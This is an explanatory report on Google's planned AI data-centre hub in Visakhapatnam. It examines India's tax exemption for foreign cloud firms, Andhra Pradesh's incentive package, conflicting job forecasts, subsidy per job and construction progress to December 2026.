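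GDN Online's *Tax relief for foreign firms using local data centres* reports that companies feared India might tax their global income just for using a data centre there. The fear was probably exaggerated, since treaties normally limit the tax to profits connected with the local establishment. But even a small risk matters to a company about to install billions of dollars of servers. Himanshu Parekh, a tax partner at KPMG India, told Business Today (*Budget 2026*, 2026) that the government was trying to prevent disputes over this issue.

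The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed the exemption in her budget speech on 1 February 2026. It covers the 21 tax years from April 2026 to March 2047. The government's Press Information Bureau justified it in *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) by saying that data centres cost a great deal upfront and take a long time to pay back, and that other countries are competing for them.

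### Who qualifies for the exemption

Parliament eased the conditions within months. The amending bill passed on 10 August 2026 and received the president's assent a week later, according to Outlook Business' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent*. PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* summarises the changes to the data-centre rules.

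| Condition | Original law | After August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government names the foreign company | Required | Dropped |
| The government approves and names the data centre | Required | Dropped |
| An Indian company operates the data centre | Must also own it | May own or lease it |
| The foreign company owns and operates none of the infrastructure | Required | Required |
| Sales to Indian users go through an Indian reseller | Required | Required |
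| The foreign company supplies information to the tax authorities | Required | Required |

The change on leasing could matter a great deal at Visakhapatnam. Google's foreign companies cannot own the servers if they want the exemption, so an Indian company such as Raiden would have to own and run them, probably in buildings owned by AdaniConneX. Under the original rule, that arrangement might not have qualified because Raiden would not own the data centre. It now appears to qualify, although Rao points out in *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026* that the government can still add conditions by rule.

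The Indian operator still pays tax. If it belongs to the same group as the foreign company, it can avoid disputes with the tax authorities over its prices by charging its costs plus 15%, a markup the law treats as a safe harbour. For example, if Raiden spent Rs 1,000 crore a year running servers for Google, it would charge Rs 1,150 crore and pay tax on a profit of Rs 150 crore. At a rate of about 25%, which is common for Indian companies, the tax would be roughly Rs 38 crore.

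The amount of tax India will collect on sales to its own residents is less certain. Rao writes in *Budget 2026 Explainer* that the Indian reseller must pay tax on its profit, but the foreign company's share of the sale is exempt if it meets the conditions. Bloomberg Government says the exemption does not apply to services for Indian customers. The official wording favours Rao's reading. On that reading, if a customer paid Rs 100 for cloud storage and the reseller passed Rs 90 to Google abroad, India would tax only the reseller's profit from the remaining Rs 10.

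Google expects to use this hub largely for people in India, so the reseller's margin matters more here than it would for a hub that mostly serves other countries. The tax lawyers Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala (2026) found in *Rewiring digital nexus* that the original law left several questions unresolved, including how much of a company's income the exemption covers. Google also earns much of its money from advertising, but the official explanations discuss only cloud services.

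### Whether the relief followed Google's pledge

Sitharaman announced the exemption about three and a half months after Google made its pledge, but Google already had some assurance on tax. On the day of the pledge, Andhra Pradesh's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, said the state and national governments had worked together to remove the tax obstacles to the project. "We ensured there is no backdated taxation in this area," he said in CIO Insider's *Google to Invest $10 Billion in Data Center in South India* (2025). He added that they had clarified the meaning of "permanent establishment".

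A longer tax break was also under discussion by then. State officials told The News Minute in October 2025 that the national government had offered nothing specifically for Google, but that a draft data-centre policy would apply to the hub once the national cabinet approved it. The draft reportedly included a tax exemption of up to 20 years, close to the 21 that Sitharaman later proposed. Google probably expected favourable tax treatment when it made its pledge, though Parliament had not yet approved it.

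Lokesh's account suggests that tax was part of the negotiations over the hub, but it doesn't establish that Google asked for this exemption. The evidence of lobbying is clearer for the August changes. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, said it had been "strongly advocating" a simple test in place of case-by-case approvals, according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). In answers republished in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, the government acknowledges that it allowed leasing after hearing that the ownership rule was too restrictive, but it doesn't name the companies or groups that complained.

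Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, said the tax holiday could attract the $200 billion of investment he hoped for. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon had pledged about a third of that before the budget, though they may have been counting on some kind of tax relief.

### Objections from Indian companies

Indian operators including Yotta and ESDS objected that the exemption favoured foreign firms. Vaishnaw replied that domestic data centres would receive the same tax benefits, according to Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms*. A trade association for local operators also disliked the budget's description of Indian businesses as "resellers".

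Vaishnaw's reply addresses only part of the complaint. A foreign cloud company gets the same exemption whether it rents from an independent Indian data centre or from its own Indian subsidiary, so the rule treats data-centre owners equally. But an Indian cloud company that sells computing abroad pays Indian tax on its whole profit, while a foreign competitor using the same building does not. The foreign company may pay tax at home instead, in which case India gives up revenue without reducing that company's total tax bill much.

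### Objections from rival states

Karnataka, home to the technology centre of Bengaluru, led the criticism of the state package. Its IT minister, Priyank Kharge, asked whether any state could afford Rs 22,000 crore of subsidies. He said Andhra Pradesh's liabilities had reached nearly Rs 10 lakh crore and that it had borrowed more than Rs 1.61 lakh crore in one year. India's national auditor had found that Andhra Pradesh had the largest revenue deficit of any state in 2022–23, when Karnataka had a surplus.

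Over 15 years, the package averages about Rs 1,467 crore a year, less than 1% of the annual borrowing that Kharge cited, so the argument that Andhra Pradesh cannot afford it is weaker than those totals make it seem. A state with a deficit still has to borrow for any cash it pays out, but Google's incentives alone will not determine whether Andhra Pradesh can manage its debt.

Officials in Andhra Pradesh told The News Minute that most states offer similar benefits. At least 15 states have data-centre policies, according to a 2025 government answer to the Rajya Sabha, parliament's upper house. The comparison below uses The News Minute's list and, for Madhya Pradesh, Invest MP's *Incentives for IT/ITES units*.

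| State | Land | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh, for Google | 25% off 480 acres | Rs 1 off a unit for up to 15 years; no duty |
| Karnataka | 10% subsidy on up to 10 acres outside Bengaluru Urban district | No duty for 5 years |
| Maharashtra | None listed | Rs 1 off a unit for 5 years; no duty, permanently |
| Tamil Nadu | 50% subsidy on up to 10 acres, with conditions | No duty for 5 years |
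| Uttar Pradesh | 25–50% subsidy, up to Rs 75 crore | No duty for 10 years |
| Madhya Pradesh | Up to 75% off | Rs 2 off a unit for the first five data centres, Rs 1 for others |

Andhra Pradesh's subsidy rates are fairly ordinary, and Madhya Pradesh's are higher, but Madhya Pradesh has a much lower limit. It pays up to 25% of capital costs, capped at Rs 125 crore per project, while Google's project in Andhra Pradesh can receive 17 times that amount at a rate of 10%. Karnataka officials also said their state does not refund SGST, the concession that critics have questioned most. Andhra Pradesh's package is unusual mainly for its size and length, and the project is also unusually large.

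Global Trade Alert's *India (Andhra Pradesh): Incentives approved for Raiden Infotech India Private Limited* (2025) classifies the package as three measures that are certainly harmful to trade. That classification concerns the effect on competitors in other countries and is little help in judging whether Andhra Pradesh has made a good bargain.

### Andhra Pradesh's case for the package

Lokesh answered Kharge by joking that some of Andhra's investments were spicy enough to burn the neighbours. His economic argument is that Google will transform Visakhapatnam as Microsoft transformed Hyderabad. In Lokmat Times' *Google will change Vizag’s landscape like Microsoft transformed Hyderabad* (2025), he predicted a Rs 48,000 crore impact on the local economy over five years and a 25-fold multiplier. If both figures refer to Google's spending, they are inconsistent, because Rs 48,000 crore is about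 half the approved investment rather than 25 times that amount.

CIO Insider reported a forecast that the hub would contribute Rs 10,518 crore a year to the state's economy from 2028 to 2032. The state would need to collect about 14% of that as revenue to recover the package's average yearly cost. Indian states typically raise around 7% of their output in taxes of their own, and at that rate the state would recover only about half the cost.

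The result reverses if only the capital subsidy and the power discount count as costs. Together they are capped at Rs 6,929 crore, or Rs 462 crore a year over 15 years, and the state would need to collect only 4.4% of the extra output to cover them. Andhra Pradesh could gain overall if the forecast is right and Google would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If Google would have come anyway, the full Rs 22,002 crore is closer to the true cost.

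The state also points to investors who came after Google. Naidu said in November 2026 that Andhra Pradesh had attracted proposals worth Rs 32.49 lakh crore since June 2024, Aruna reported. That total counts proposed investment rather than actual spending, and it starts 16 months before Google's announcement. Closer to the hub, the state approved a Rs 31,387 crore data centre at Amanam, near Visakhapatnam, in August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026). Google's presence may have encouraged that project, but the state was already trying to attract data centres before Google signed.

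Later projects can also need subsidies. According to Telecom Live's *Andhra Pradesh clears over 800 acres*, Reliance is getting about 855 acres at a 25% discount for a Rs 1.08 lakh crore data centre up the coast, along with incentives the state designed for it. If Reliance's subsidies were worth a quarter of its investment, as Google's are, they would come to Rs 27,000 crore. The state can't fairly count Reliance's investment as a return on Google's subsidies without also counting Reliance's subsidies. Google's plan to assemble AI hardware in Visakhapatnam is more directly linked to the hub, but The New Indian Express described it as a new initiative, not a finished plant.

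Andhra Pradesh has refused to release its memorandum of understanding with Google, according to Deccan Herald's *Andhra govt refuses to disclose Google data centre MoU*. The Human Rights Forum had asked whether the agreement included privacy protections and rules on keeping data in India. Without the document, outsiders can't check whether Google made any binding promise on investment or capacity in return for the incentives.

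## Jobs, local industry and economic forecasts

Andhra Pradesh has defended the hub largely by citing the jobs it expects, but published estimates range from a few hundred to 188,220, mainly because they include different groups of workers. One estimate may cover only the technicians on site, while another also includes builders, suppliers' staff and employees of firms that have yet to move to Visakhapatnam.

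### Four kinds of job

Construction employs the most people on site, but only for a few years. The construction jobs Microsoft lists for its own Indian data centres are for electricians, pipefitters, carpenters, steel and concrete workers, and earth movers.

Permanent jobs on site are far fewer. Microsoft's list of these jobs includes IT operations, mechanical and electrical engineering, building maintenance and security. The staff replace failed parts and keep the power and cooling running, and their number grows much more slowly than the number of servers.

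Supplier jobs are at companies that sell to the project, from transformer makers to caterers. Economists usually estimate them with a multiplier, the number of extra jobs for each direct one. The result depends heavily on how much the project buys locally, since an imported server supports few jobs in Andhra Pradesh.

Jobs credited to wider use of AI are the hardest to trace to the hub. If a company in Vijayawada grows because it rents computing power from Google, that growth is an effect of the hub only if the company couldn't have rented the same service from Google's existing cloud regions in Mumbai or Delhi.

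### Google's own figures

Google has not said how many permanent staff will work at Vizag. The closest it has come is in a Gulf News report, where Smith told AFP that each facility "sustains hundreds of specialist on-site roles" once it opens and is designed to operate for at least 20 years. If each of the three campuses counts as a facility, that could mean from about 600 to nearly 3,000 roles in total.

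Visakhapatnam's member of parliament, Bharat, expects a total near the bottom of that range. He predicted "a few hundreds of jobs" across the three sites and said "Maybe 1000 would be a rough ballpark", as Kumar reported in *Vizag MP Bharat On Why Google’s AI Hub Will Create Fewer Jobs* (2026). Bharat supports the project and has reason to quote a high number, so his low estimate deserves more weight than most.

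Smith's other figures are company averages. He said a typical Google data-centre development employs about 4,200 construction workers a year for three to five years, and that Google supports nine more jobs in the community for every job inside a data centre. An AFP story published by the Ugandan newspaper New Vision presented the 4,200 figure as a forecast for Vizag.

If each campus were an average development and all three were under construction at once, they would employ 12,600 builders. A permanent staff of 1,000 would add 9,000 community jobs at Google's ratio, for a total of about 22,600. This total is generous because the builders and permanent staff would mostly work at different times.

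In October 2025, Pemmasani Chandrasekhar, a minister in the national government, forecast a similar total of 20,000–30,000 jobs in the state, including 5,000–6,000 direct ones, according to LatestLY's *Google AI Hub Launch in Visakhapatnam To Generate INR 10000 Crore Revenue*. The direct jobs presumably include construction, since they far exceed any likely permanent staff.

### The state's forecast of 188,220 jobs

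The state published a much larger jobs estimate when its investment board cleared the project in October 2025. According to the press release quoted by TelecomTalk, the hub would support about 188,220 direct and indirect jobs a year from 2028 to 2032, in construction, operations, engineering, information technology and supply chains.

The state credited the forecasts to "independent assessments by Access Partnership (2025) and Google’s economic modelling". Google was the company seeking approval, so its modelling was not independent. Access Partnership, a consultancy, had a working relationship with Google. Its *Methodology* (2023) describes a series of reports the consultancy was launching with Google to measure the company's economic impact in 14 Asia-Pacific economies.

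| Forecast | Author | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188,220 jobs a year | Access Partnership and Google, for the state's release | 2028–2032 | Direct and indirect jobs |
| Rs 10,518 crore a year | The same | 2028–2032 | The project's contribution to state output |
| Rs 9,553 crore a year | State release, author unclear | Five years | Productivity gains from using Google Cloud |
| $2.1 trillion and 10 million jobs | State release, author unclear | By 2047 | "Comparable" digital hubs across India |
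| $688 million a year | Google | Not stated | Local activity from "a development of this kind" |
| At least $15 billion | Access Partnership, paid by Google | 2026–2030 | Output in the United States |

The figure of 188,220 "jobs per year" is the average number of people the project would keep in work, not the number of new jobs each year. Someone employed for all five years counts once in each year's total.

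The release did not explain how the modellers reached the jobs figure. Dividing the forecast output of Rs 10,518 crore by 188,220 jobs gives about Rs 5.6 lakh, or $6,400, per job, which is roughly what the average worker in Andhra Pradesh, including farm labourers and shopkeepers, produces in a year. The modellers may therefore have estimated the extra output first and divided it by something like the state's average output per worker to get the number of jobs. Machines produce most of a data centre's output, so that method would greatly overstate the jobs unless most of the money reached ordinary local businesses.

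Job forecasts depend heavily on how forecasters convert output into jobs. Oxford Economics (2018) attributed $1.3 billion of economic activity and 11,000 jobs in 2016 to all Google's American data centres. The Vizag forecast is for slightly less output, about $1.2 billion a year, but 17 times as many jobs. Lower Indian wages explain part of the difference, because the same money can pay more people, but they can't explain all of it if much of the money goes on imported equipment.

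If Google's own ratios produce about 22,600 jobs, about 165,000 more must come from elsewhere. Lokesh expects many to come from companies that follow Google. In April 2026 he repeated a forecast of "close to two lakhs" (200,000) jobs and spoke of attracting makers of power electronics, cooling systems and servers, according to Lokmat Times' *Google-backed AI hub in Vizag to create nearly 2 lakh jobs*. His forecast depends on factories that Google does not control and that may not open.

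The state's output forecasts are more plausible than its jobs forecast, but they are probably too high as well. Google's figure for local activity is $688 million, or about Rs 6,000 crore, which is a little over half of the state's Rs 10,518 crore, though Google's figure may cover a smaller area. The state also counts 2028 as the first full year of operations, but the first phase is due to open in August 2028, and Google may still be adding capacity in 2031.

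The cloud productivity forecast totals Rs 47,720 crore over five years. It is almost certainly the source of the Rs 48,000 crore impact that Lokesh predicted in October 2025. If so, he was describing gains to Google's customers, not spending by Google. Those gains would not necessarily create jobs, because a company that uses AI to answer customers' calls may produce more with fewer staff.

### The forecast for the United States

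Google's announcement of the Indian investment included a forecast of at least $15 billion in US output over 2026–2030 (Google, 2025). The company said the output would come from greater use of cloud and AI services and from the American "talent and resources" involved in developing and operating the hub. The announcement included no equivalent figure for India.

The forecast happens to equal Google's pledge, so it implies a dollar of American output for each dollar the company invests. That is possible, since engineers in the United States design Google's chips and software and the parent company earns profits there. But the hub will be open for less than two and a half of the forecast's five years, so the forecast depends on customers taking up the services quickly.

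The effect on US output also depends on what those engineers would otherwise do. If Google would otherwise have built the same capacity in Malaysia or Texas, much of the American work would have gone ahead anyway, and the hub would add little. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the $15 billion figure accounts for this. Even the full sum would be about 0.01% of US output each year.

### Subsidy per job

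In August, the state approved a Rs 31,387 crore, 512-megawatt data centre at Amanam by a company called AM AI Factory. The project is expected to employ up to 1,000 people, according to the government order reported by Business Standard, and that figure can be used to check estimates of permanent jobs.

The state-approved investment for Google's hub is Rs 87,520 crore, 2.8 times as much. At the same ratio of jobs to investment, Google's hub would have about 2,800 jobs. The table divides the incentive package's cap of Rs 22,002 crore by each job figure, including this estimate, using the midpoints of the national minister's ranges.

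| Jobs | What the figure counts | Maximum incentive per job |
|---|---|---|
| 188,220 | State forecast, direct and indirect | Rs 11.7 lakh ($13,000) |
| 25,000 | National minister, all jobs in the state | Rs 88 lakh ($101,000) |
| 5,500 | National minister, direct jobs | Rs 4 crore ($457,000) |
| 2,800 | Scaled from the Amanam project | Rs 7.9 crore ($900,000) |
| 1,000 | Bharat's upper estimate for the three sites | Rs 22 crore ($2.5 million) |

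The highest cost per job is 188 times the lowest, though the subsidy is the same in every row. Supplier jobs account for most of the difference, but the estimates also assume that jobs last for different lengths of time. If 188,220 jobs last five years, they provide about 941,000 years of work, and the subsidy is Rs 2.3 lakh per year of work. If 1,000 jobs last 20 years, they provide 20,000 years of work, and the subsidy is Rs 1.1 crore per year of work, about 47 times as much.

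The estimate of 2,800 jobs is rough. Scaling by power instead of investment gives about 1,950 jobs for one gigawatt, and using Google's full $15 billion gives about 4,200. Staffing isn't proportional to power or investment, since a site with twice as many servers doesn't need twice as many guards, but three separate campuses each need their own round-the-clock shifts. The Amanam figure is also an upper limit and may include construction workers. The scaling doesn't count jobs at suppliers.

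The most realistic range for the cost to the state per direct job is Rs 8–22 crore. The low figure of Rs 11.7 lakh is reasonable only if the state's whole jobs forecast is correct and none of those jobs would exist without the incentives.

### The assembly plant and the logistics hub

Two new facilities could add more jobs than the data centres. The first is a plant for "rack-scale AI system integration", which Google and the state announced on 1 December 2026. Workers there will fit accelerators, networking equipment and cooling systems into racks, which are tall cabinets of servers, and presumably test each rack before it goes to a campus.

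The plant will do only the final assembly of server racks, using chips made elsewhere. It should help Google because finished racks are heavy and awkward to ship, and a nearby plant can deal with faults quickly. Google has not announced the plant's cost, location, opening date or workforce.

The second facility, the Kananam Logistics Hub, is further along. In July 2026 the state allotted 91.38 acres in Anandapuram, a rural part of Visakhapatnam district, to EcoBox Industrials, Google's chosen developer. Peri (2026), in *Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park*, reported a price of Rs 55 lakh an acre, or about Rs 50 crore in total. EcoBox plans to invest Rs 1,008 crore.

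Three warehouse blocks will take up about three-quarters of the floor space. The plans also include a light manufacturing block of about 22,500 square metres, a smaller block for data-centre and related activities, and offices. The manufacturing block would be an obvious place to assemble racks, though neither Google nor the state has said the plant will go there.

Google has made only a limited commitment to the logistics hub. It plans to use the buildings in phases, subject to final agreements, and has the right of first refusal to buy them once they are operating, but is not obliged to do so. If Google doesn't need the later phases, EcoBox can lease or sell the space to others. The New Indian Express reported that the hub would also serve e-commerce, car and consumer-goods companies.

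| Plan | Land | Money | Opening date | Expected jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack assembly plant | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Kananam Logistics Hub | 91.38 acres allotted | Rs 1,008 crore planned by EcoBox | No date found | About 5,000 |
| Buying from local firms | Not applicable | No spending target | Policy announced April 2026 | None announced |

Lokesh called the 5,000 logistics jobs "the first major step" in building an AI industry around the hub, according to Kumar's *Lokesh Reveals the Master Plan Behind Google Jobs* (2026). He was answering supporters of the opposition YSR Congress Party, who said the data centre would employ nobody. But 5,000 looks high for the planned buildings, which would have about 36 square metres of floor per worker. Warehouses often have twice that. The total may include construction jobs or assume a busy factory.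 Many of the jobs could also be at companies unrelated to AI.

Google has given the least detail about its plan to buy from local firms. At the groundbreaking, Google Cloud promised a "local-first procurement approach for vital infrastructure activities" and said it would bring small and medium-sized firms under its global safety and operating standards. Learning those standards could help a local contractor win work on other large projects. But Google did not define "local" or say what share of its spending would go to local firms. They could supply concrete, fencing or meals for the site and still receive none of the much larger budget for servers.

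### Training and community programmes

Google announced most of its local programmes in April 2026, after a community impact assessment, and added others in December.

| Programme | Partner | What it offers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills Trade and Readiness (STAR) | None named | Construction, welding and facility operations | More than 1,000 people |
| Cloud and AI courses | ICT Academy | Cloud computing and generative AI for students and educators | 1,200 or more |
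| Fishing communities | Sambhav Foundation | Satellite navigation, weather apps, cold storage and digital payments | More than 1,000 people |
| NARI Shakti | Learning Links Foundation | Business and financial training for women on low incomes | More than 10,000 women |
| Google Udaan India Fund | ChangeX | Grants to schools and social enterprises | No figure found |
| Teacher training | None named | Use of Gemini | No figure found |
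| Health training | King George Hospital | AI training for clinicians | No figure found |

The four programmes with targets would reach more than 13,200 people, about three-quarters of them women running or starting very small businesses. This training may help them a great deal, but it won't prepare them for work at a data centre. Google separately plans a watershed programme and courses in operating solar and battery equipment.

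STAR is the programme most closely tied to the hub. Its target of 1,000 trainees is about a quarter of the 4,200 builders at an average Google development, and equal to the number of permanent staff that Bharat expects. Google did not promise the trainees jobs. By early December 2026 it had not reported how many people had enrolled in any of the programmes, finished a course or found work. NYOOOZ's *Google’s Andhra Pradesh plan adds an AI equipment facility and logistics campus* (2026) described the December programmes as plans.

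### Who will be hired

Residents had doubts about the jobs from the start. The day after Google's announcement, Readwhere's *Vizag AI Hub Faces Job Opportunity Questions* questioned how many there would be and how much local people would benefit. A year later, shopkeeper Gubbala Ramanamma told AFP that people were promoting the hub as a source of education and work for residents' children, while her neighbourhood was already short of water.

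Gutta Rohith of the Human Rights Forum objects to the type of investment. "We need mass employment and labour-intensive industries, not high-capital industries," he told AFP. A comparison with another project in Visakhapatnam supports him on employment. Imaginative Techno Solutions plans an IT office there that would create 2,600 jobs for Rs 140 crore, according to NewsMeter's *Google $15B AI hub to new GCCs*. That is about Rs 5.4 lakh per job, compared with Rs 87.5 crore per job at Google's hub, which would have 1,000 permanent staff.

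Bharat does not dispute that data centres employ few people, but he argues that Google's presence will persuade other large companies to come and that they will do most of the hiring. This is a better argument for the hub than the jobs it will provide itself, but jobs that depend on other companies arriving later do little for people who need work now. Literacy is low in Tarluvada, so many farmers there may lack the qualifications for the new jobs. Some were still waiting in 2026 for the work the state had offered in return for their land.

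In response to doubts about jobs, Google says there will be nine jobs outside its data centres for every one inside. Villagers are most likely to find work in construction, catering, cleaning and security. Google has announced no hiring quota for Tarluvada or the other villages beside the campuses, and Adani, Airtel and their contractors will do much of the hiring.

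## The construction schedule and progress so far

The jobs will come only as the campuses are built. By early December 2026, work had apparently not gone beyond clearing and levelling land. Google expects the first phase to be running in late 2028 and the whole hub in about 2031.

### From the first agreements to December 2026

Google and Andhra Pradesh appear to have made two agreements in December 2024, about a week apart. One covered AI tools for government departments and training for students, developers and start-ups, according to South First's *Google partners with Andhra Pradesh government*. Naidu told a conference of district officials on 11 December that the state had just signed an agreement with Google about Visakhapatnam, according to The Week's *Google Andhra Pradesh eyeing big AI opportunity in Vizag CM Chandrababu Naidu* (2024).

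South First's *Google to make Visakhapatnam its hub for future investments* (2024) mentions only the agreement of 5 December and treats the plans that Bikash Koley presented to Naidu on 11 December as a follow-up to it.

| Date | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | Google and the state agree to work together on AI tools and training | Agreement |
| 11 December 2024 | Naidu announces an agreement on Visakhapatnam | Agreement |
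| 8–10 October 2025 | The SIPB and then the cabinet approve Raiden's plan | Approval |
| 14 October 2025 | Google announces the $15 billion investment | Pledge |
| 2 December 2025 | The state orders the transfer of land to Adani Infra | Approval |
| February 2026 | Clearing begins at Adavivaram, judging by satellite images | Site work |
| 18 February 2026 | Google sets out its cable routes | Plan |
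| 18 April 2026 | Tarluvada and Rambilli receive environmental clearance | Approval |
| 28 April 2026 | Google breaks ground at Tarluvada | Site work |
| 10 June 2026 | Adavivaram receives environmental clearance | Approval |
| July 2026 | Adani reports a signed order for 400 megawatts | Contract |
| 24 July 2026 | Adani Energy Solutions announces that it has won the Pendurthi transmission project | Contract |
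| 20 August 2026 | The state eases the terms of the Adani companies' land agreements | Approval |
| 26 September 2026 | Buyers register the deeds for Tarluvada and Rambilli | Land purchase |
| 12 November 2026 | Naidu names 15 August 2028 for the inauguration | Target |
| 1 December 2026 | Google announces a rack assembly plant and a logistics hub | Plan |

Nearly every step before the ground-breaking was paperwork. Koley called the ceremony the "first concrete milestone" of the investment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Breaks Ground on Indian AI Megahub*. The ceremony took place six and a half months after Google's announcement, which is quick for a project of this size, and only ten days after the first environmental clearances. Google Cloud reported that Google and the state held a supplier conference alongside it, so they probably still had most of the purchasing to do.

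Google had been studying the area for longer. If Smith's 12 to 24 months for environmental assessments are counted back from the ground-breaking, the Visakhapatnam studies took place between April 2024 and April 2025, around the time of the first agreements.

### The completion dates

Business Standard's *Google eyes first phase of Vizag AI hub by 2028* (2026), the original version of Smith's August interview, says Google hoped to finish building the first phase within 24 to 30 months and start initial operations soon afterwards. It also says the company expected the phase to be operating by late 2028.

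| Source | Date of statement | What should be ready | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade report | April 2026 | The three data-centre sites | July 2028 |
| Smith | 27 August 2026 | Construction of the first phase | August 2028 to February 2029 |
| Smith | 27 August 2026 | First phase in operation | Late 2028 |
| Smith | 27 August 2026 | All phases in operation | About August 2031 |
| Naidu | 12 November 2026 | The data centre, completed and inaugurated | 15 August 2028 |

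Smith's dates for the first phase are compatible only if construction goes fairly well, because the phase must be finished within about 28 months of the interview to be running by the end of 2028. If construction took 30 months, it would end in late February 2029, and operations would start later still. In two interviews published in October, Google's target was simply 2028.

Naidu's date is 12 days before the earliest date in Smith's range. Naidu probably chose August 15 because it is India's Independence Day. Aruna reported him as saying that the data centre would be "completed and inaugurated" that day, but he almost certainly meant the first phase, because Google expects the rest to take three more years. The state could hold a ceremony in one finished building before Google's services were running there.

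Reuters reported in mid-2025 that the state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, expected 1.6 gigawatts of data centres that the state had already secured to be working within 24 months. It is unclear whether that figure included Google's gigawatt. If it did, his forecast was more than a year too early.

Smith's five-year target for the whole hub assumes Google does not expand the project in the meantime. He was "pretty optimistic" about the target but said the timing would depend on how quickly Google learned from the first phase, since the first building is often the slowest and most expensive. A slow start might therefore not delay the later buildings as much.

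### The size of the first phase

Google has not said how much capacity the first phase will have, and neither the state nor Adani appears to have given a figure. The closest figure is the 400 megawatts in AdaniConneX's signed order, but Adani has not said that all of it will open at the same time. Google could meet its 2028 target with a single building of a few tens of megawatts, so the opening date alone is a poor guide to how much of the hub will be working.

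To open all 400 megawatts on Naidu's date, AdaniConneX would have to complete an average of about 14.5 megawatts a month from the ground-breaking. It built its existing capacity over about five years, at less than one megawatt a month. One large campus is easier to build quickly than several small ones in different cities, but a smaller first phase is more likely than the full 400 megawatts by that date.

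### Progress at each campus

| Campus | Land | Environmental clearance | Latest reported work | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada | Bought, 266.7 acres | April 2026 | Clearing and terracing | None reported |
| Adavivaram | Leased, about 166 acres | June 2026 | Clearing | None reported |
| Rambilli | Bought, 159.2 acres | April 2026 | None reported | None reported |

Work is furthest along at Tarluvada. When Reuters visited on 3 August, the hillside above the site was bare red earth cut into steps, and earthmovers were still at work, according to its story on AsiaOne. In October, more than five months after the ceremony, AFP described excavators clearing forest and farmland. The New Indian Express reported that the plot where Chandala Sadamma had grown mangoes and cashews was by then bare red earth.

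The land deeds for Tarluvada and Rambilli were registered on 26 September, according to Andhrajyothy's *Land Registration Completed for Google Data Centers in Vizag* (2026), a Telugu-language report. The buyers were Vizag Mega Data Center Park Limited and Vizag Rambilli Data Center Park, which appear to be the Adani Group's project companies, although the headline describes the data centres as Google's. The buyers can now offer the land to lenders as security. If Airtel's Nxtra is still going to build at Rambilli, it will presumably need to lease or buy the site from Adani.

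Much less has happened at the other two campuses. Workers had cleared land at Adavivaram by the spring, but no later report describes foundations or buildings. In mid-October the Press Trust of India still called the development at Mudasarlova and Tarluvada "proposed". In the same story, published by The New Indian Express, the agency reported that Airtel was investing in cable-landing infrastructure at Rambilli. The landing station is therefore likely to be there, though the agency did not report that work had begun.

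The companies have announced few contracts. Besides the 400-megawatt order, Adani Energy Solutions has the Pendurthi transmission contract, which also serves other customers. Google and its partners do not appear to have named a main building contractor or announced orders for transformers, generators or servers for the hub. Companies often keep such orders private, so they may already have placed some. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, so AdaniConneX would need to have ordered them by now to open a large first phase on time.

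### How much has been spent

Neither Google nor its partners appear to have published how much they have spent on the hub. If Google spread its $15 billion evenly over five years, it would have spent about $2.75 billion by the end of November 2026, far more than it costs to clear and level land.

The land accounts for little of the investment. The two purchased sites cover about 426 acres. Even at an illustrative price of Rs 1 crore an acre, twice what the state offered the families at Tarluvada, the land would have cost Rs 426 crore (about $49 million), or 0.3% of Google's pledge, and Adani apparently paid for it. Google may have paid for design work, cable surveys or equipment deposits, none of which would be visible at the site.

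Low spending at this stage is normal because servers are the largest cost and companies install them last. But it leaves most of the pledged money to be spent in the final years. If Google had spent $1 billion by the end of 2027, for example, it would need to average nearly $4.7 billion a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach $15 billion on time.

### What could delay the opening

Smith said Google was working on the cables, renewable power, transmission lines and buildings in parallel so that they would all be ready together. Not all of them are needed on the first day.

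| Part | What it needs first | Position in early December 2026 | Risk to a 2028 opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Land and environmental clearance | Earthworks at Tarluvada | High |
| Grid connection | Substations and power lines | Pendurthi due around January 2029 | High for a large first phase, lower for a small one |
| Environmental clearance | A site and a plan | Granted for all three campuses, facing legal challenges | Hard to predict |
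| Servers | Finished halls with power and cooling | No order announced | Low |
| Undersea cables | Permits and a landing station | Routes announced | Low |
| New clean power | Solar farms, wind farms or other plants | No contract announced | Low |

AdaniConneX has little time to spare. If testing the power and cooling takes three months, and installing and testing the servers takes another three, it would have to finish the first building by mid-February 2028 for Google to be ready on 15 August 2028. That is a little over 14 months after early December 2026, with the 2027 monsoon in the middle. This is probably achievable for one building, but difficult for a large part of the campus. Aiming for the end of December 2028 instead would add four and a half months.

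A grid connection is equally essential, because Google cannot test a full building without power. The existing network may support a small first phase. For a larger one, Google will need the state to finish its local substations, which have no published completion date, and may also need the Pendurthi project, which is not due until early 2029. Google might therefore open a building in 2028 but be unable to run it at full load until 2029.

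An adverse court ruling on the environmental clearances would disrupt the schedule most. A full reassessment of Tarluvada could easily take a year, which would rule out opening in 2028. Google could try to open one of the other two campuses first, but the opponents are challenging those clearances too, and both sites seem to be further behind.

Servers are less likely to cause a delay. Google could redirect machines to Visakhapatnam from other planned sites, and could ship the first racks from another location if its planned assembly plant is not ready. Existing fibre can carry the hub's early traffic if the new undersea cables are late.

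The servers can also run before new solar and wind farms are ready, since the grid can supply electricity from other sources. Opening without the farms would make it harder for Google to meet the state's 70% renewable rule and its own promise to exceed it.

### Google's 2020 pledge to India

Google has made a large pledge to India before. In July 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a $10 billion fund to invest in the country over five to seven years. Two days later, Google agreed to pay $4.5 billion for 7.7% of Jio Platforms, the telecoms and digital company controlled by Reliance Industries. In January 2022 Google committed up to $1 billion to Bharti Airtel, with $700 million for shares and up to $300 million for commercial agreements.

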